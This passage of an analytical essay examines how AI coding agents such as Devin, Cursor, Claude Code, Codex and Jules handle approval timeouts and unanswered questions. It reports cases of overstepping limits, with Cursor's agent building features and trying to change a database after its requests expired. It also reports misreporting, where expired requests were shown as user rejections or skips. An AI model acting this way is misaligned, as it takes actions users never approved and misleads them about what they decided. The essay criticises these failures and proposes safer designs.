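Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, has a much shorter timer. According to *Interactive Planning*, a page of Devin's manual, the user has thirty seconds by default to respond to a plan before Devin proceeds. Someone reading 240 words a minute can read 120 words in that time, which isn't enough for a detailed plan with extracts of code. A user who is watching the screen has time to click "Wait for my approval" and then read at leisure, but a user who is away will miss the chance.

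Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) describes a different rule. Devin rates its confidence as green, yellow or red, waits for approval if it is unsure of its plan, and otherwise proceeds. Cognition also announced in May 2025 that it would phase out the setting that controls whether Devin proceeds automatically, but in July 2026 the manual still described a thirty-second timer and explained where to change the setting. The manual is probably the better guide to what Devin does now, because it was still in use more than a year after the announcement, but Cognition may not have updated it. Under either rule, a user can tell Devin to wait.

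If an agent waits for an answer only when it rates a plan as doubtful, the user can save their attention for the plans that need it, provided that the ratings are good. Cognition reports that tasks Devin rates green are twice as likely as those it rates red to lead to code that the project accepts. If 30 per cent of red-rated tasks succeeded, 60 per cent of green-rated ones would, and the other 40 per cent would fail after Devin had gone ahead without asking. An agent can also give a high confidence rating to a task it has misunderstood.

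### A refusal that nobody made

The code editor Cursor has a built-in agent with several modes. In Agent mode it can edit files and run commands, while in Plan mode it should only prepare a plan. To switch modes, the agent prompts the user to approve or reject the change.

A Cursor user explicitly asked for Plan mode, then turned to another task. On returning, the user found a message from the agent saying that the user had rejected Plan mode. The user had not rejected it and had received no notification of the request. According to a reply in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, requests to switch modes expire after 15 seconds. If a request expires while the user is working in another window, Cursor reports it to the agent as a rejection. Asking for Plan mode in the original instruction does not avoid the problem, because the agent still has to request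 the switch.

In an earlier report, *Wait for Plan mode acceptance by user before continuing*, a user asked the agent to plan a new feature and then ignored its request to enter Plan mode. After some time, perhaps minutes, the request disappeared and the agent built the feature without the planning step. The reply called this a known issue and suggested giving the agent a written rule never to edit files in Plan mode. That rule seems unlikely to help here, because the agent never entered Plan mode.

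Treating no answer as "no" left the agent free to edit files, because it was asking to enter a mode with fewer powers. In most consent designs the same rule is cautious, because the proposed action does not happen. The waterworks program would have the agent's fault if it normally closed valves by itself, asked permission to switch to only giving advice, and kept closing valves when nobody answered.

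When the agent asks to leave Plan mode, the same timer rejects the request if nobody answers. In *Switch Timer is useless*, a user describes telling the agent to carry out a finished plan, then letting its request to switch modes expire. Cursor told the agent that the user had rejected the switch and that it should not try again. The agent was stuck in Plan mode and could not edit code, which wasted the user's time but changed nothing without permission.

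| Request that expires | What Cursor tells the agent | What the agent can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| To enter Plan mode | The user rejected the switch | Edit files and run commands |
| To leave Plan mode | The user rejected the switch, so do not try again | Plan only |

Always ending the timer in Plan mode would be the cautious choice in both cases, but it would delay the second user, who had already told the agent to go ahead. Both users had stated what they wanted before the agent asked, so the simplest improvement would be for the agent to follow those instructions without asking.

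Cursor has a setting that approves mode switches automatically, but it applies to all of them. A user who turns it on so that the agent enters Plan mode also lets the agent leave Plan mode and start editing without asking. A user can avoid this by selecting Plan mode by hand before sending the instruction. System notifications can alert a user who is in another window, but they do not extend the 15-second limit. As of 25 August 2026, no fix had been announced in the thread about the limit.

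### Silence, refusal and absence

When a request times out, the software cannot determine whether the user is away or still thinking. The agent should drop a proposal after a refusal, because the user has made a decision, but it should be able to ask again if the user was away. Cursor recorded expired requests as rejections, so the agent could not distinguish a timeout from a refusal. The user who got stuck in Plan mode suggested marking such requests as expired and letting the agent retry.

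Cursor had a separate timer on questions from the agent, and it could run out while the user was typing an answer. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user complained in June 2026 that this deleted the half-written text. The reply said that recent versions had no such timer and would wait as long as necessary. The user then tested a panel left untouched, one with a partly typed answer and one with an option selected but not submitted. All three still timed out, and Cursor told the agent that the user had skipped the questions. A later reply acknowledged that this should not happen, and the cases were passed to Cursor's engineers.

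An agent that skips a question can cause serious problems. In *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a user reported that after its questions timed out, the agent started building while still in Plan mode and tried to change a database. The reply called this a known issue and advised answering before the timeout. In *Cursor Agent keeps skipping questions in plan mode*, Jeremy_Taylor reported a similar fault, which the reply called "a known class of bugs". These reports show that several people had these failures, but not how common they were.

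Anthropic has also moved away from timed answers. Claude Code used to choose an answer itself if the user did not respond to a question within 60 seconds, according to a complaint in *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*. Anthropic later announced in a release note that Claude Code would no longer continue by default when a question went unanswered. Users can turn on a timer of one, five or ten minutes.

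### Codex and questions that stay open

The evidence about OpenAI's Codex is less clear. In *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, a post written under a pen name on a software vendor's blog, Mercer (2026) says that a Codex question can have a time limit, after which the program showing it may choose an answer. Mercer also says that a request for a setting to turn this off was still open on OpenAI's issue tracker on 31 July 2026.

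The claim is plausible, but OpenAI's own documents do not confirm it. *Codex App Server* described requests for user input in June 2026 without mentioning a timer. *Unlocking the Codex harness* explains that when the agent needs something such as an approval, the server can pause the agent's work until the client, the program in front of the user, responds. A timer inside the client would be compatible with this description, and OpenAI may have added one after June.

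A test version of Codex from September 2026 asks a question and keeps working while the question stays open, according to *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026), an unofficial summary of changes to its code. For example, an agent that is renaming part of a program might ask whether the old name should still work. The user can answer when convenient or skip the question. New questions show a countdown, which disappears once the user opens the answer box or starts typing. That would prevent the loss of half-written answers that a Cursor user complained about, though the summary does not explain what happens if the countdown reaches zero.

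An answer can arrive too late. If the agent has already removed the old name from 40 files when the user replies that the name must still work, the agent has to repair them. This design works best when the agent can start with parts of the task that do not depend on the answer.

### What a timer saves and what it risks

The case for timers is that an agent can waste hours waiting for a trivial answer. Tsukuboshi (2026) points out in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that if a user steps away while Claude Code is showing a question, work stops until they return.

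Suppose an agent with three hours of work left asks a question at 6 p.m., just after the user has gone home. If it waits, the user answers at 9 a.m. and has the result at noon. If it guesses correctly, the result is ready when the user arrives. If it guesses wrongly, the user spends an hour undoing the work, the agent starts again, and the result is ready at 1 p.m.

Waiting therefore takes three hours of the user's morning, while guessing takes four hours if the guess is wrong and none if it is right. On average, guessing is faster if the agent is wrong less than three-quarters of the time. More generally, if *w* is the time the work takes and *c* is the time needed to undo a mistake, guessing is faster on average when the chance of a wrong guess is below *w*/(*w* + *c*). If a wrong guess damages a live database and repairing it takes 300 hours, the limit drops from 75 per cent to about 1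 per cent.

The argument for timers is strong when the agent works on a copy that the user can discard, as Jules does, but weak when the agent can change a database. It also assumes that the user will notice a wrong guess in the morning, so the agent should at least list the questions that nobody answered and what it assumed instead. A message saying that the user "skipped" or "rejected" something makes a wrong guess harder to notice, because it attributes the agent's assumption to the user.

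Opponents of timers also point to users who are doing something else. Another person in the Cursor thread objected that the 15-second limit made it harder to work on several things at once. Google presents Jules's timer as a way to stop watching the agent, and a user who wants the work done can leave it alone. A Cursor user who wanted a plan first could not safely do so, because of both the length of the timer and what happened when it ran out.

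### Requests that lapse without acting

Developers can set an agent to stop if nobody answers within a time limit. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide to using the internet company Cloudflare's tools, describes a program that asks for approval of an expense and waits up to seven days. It can send a reminder after four hours and refer the request to a manager after 24 hours. If nobody approves the expense within seven days, the program reports an error and stops. Cloudflare says a request can stay open for months without keeping the agent running, so a long wait need not use much computing power.

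A few lines of code determine whether this default is safe. Cloudflare's timeout example checks for a missing approval before continuing, but its basic example does not. If an expired request returns no approval, as the timeout example assumes, a program copied from the basic example alone would process the expense after a week without an answer.

OpenClaw, an AI agent that can work through Codex, uses shorter limits, and its documentation mentions a ten-minute window for some approvals. When a request times out, OpenClaw returns a failure to Codex, so the agent can continue its turn but does not get permission for the action. A late "yes" cannot authorise the action after the request has closed, because circumstances may have changed since the user considered it. A car has to check the next lane again after the driver confirms a lane change for a similar reason.

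If unanswered requests lapse, an urgent repair might not happen because the only person who could approve it was asleep. Reminders and a second approver reduce that risk without treating silence as agreement, but somebody has to be willing to receive the messages.

### Google's second agent

Google has kept automatic approval in Jules but added a second agent, which reviews and improves plans that no person has to approve before any code runs (*Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans*, 2026). Google says that this takes slightly longer and reduces task failure rates by 9.5 per cent.

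Google does not explain how it measured the 9.5 per cent reduction in failures, what counts as a failure, or whether the reduction is relative or in percentage points. If 20 per cent of tasks failed before, a relative reduction would leave 18.1 per cent failing, while a reduction in percentage points would leave 10.5 per cent. The figure appears to compare automatically approved plans with and without the second agent. It does not measure the effect of the timer, which would require comparing plans that went ahead automatically with plans that waited for the user. The second agent may be good at finding a missing step, but it cannot ask an absent user which of two reasonable results they wanted.

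Neither Google nor Cognition cites a controlled study to support its timer, and the replies on Cursor's forum contain no evidence for choosing 15 seconds. The drone experiments with veto designs are a poor substitute because their operators were at the controls throughout, but an agent's timer often runs when the user has left. A company could test these timers by randomly choosing, for each task, whether the agent waits for approval, proceeds after thirty seconds or proceeds after ten minutes. It would need to count the tasks that failed and the changes that users later reversed, and measure how long it took users to get a usable result.
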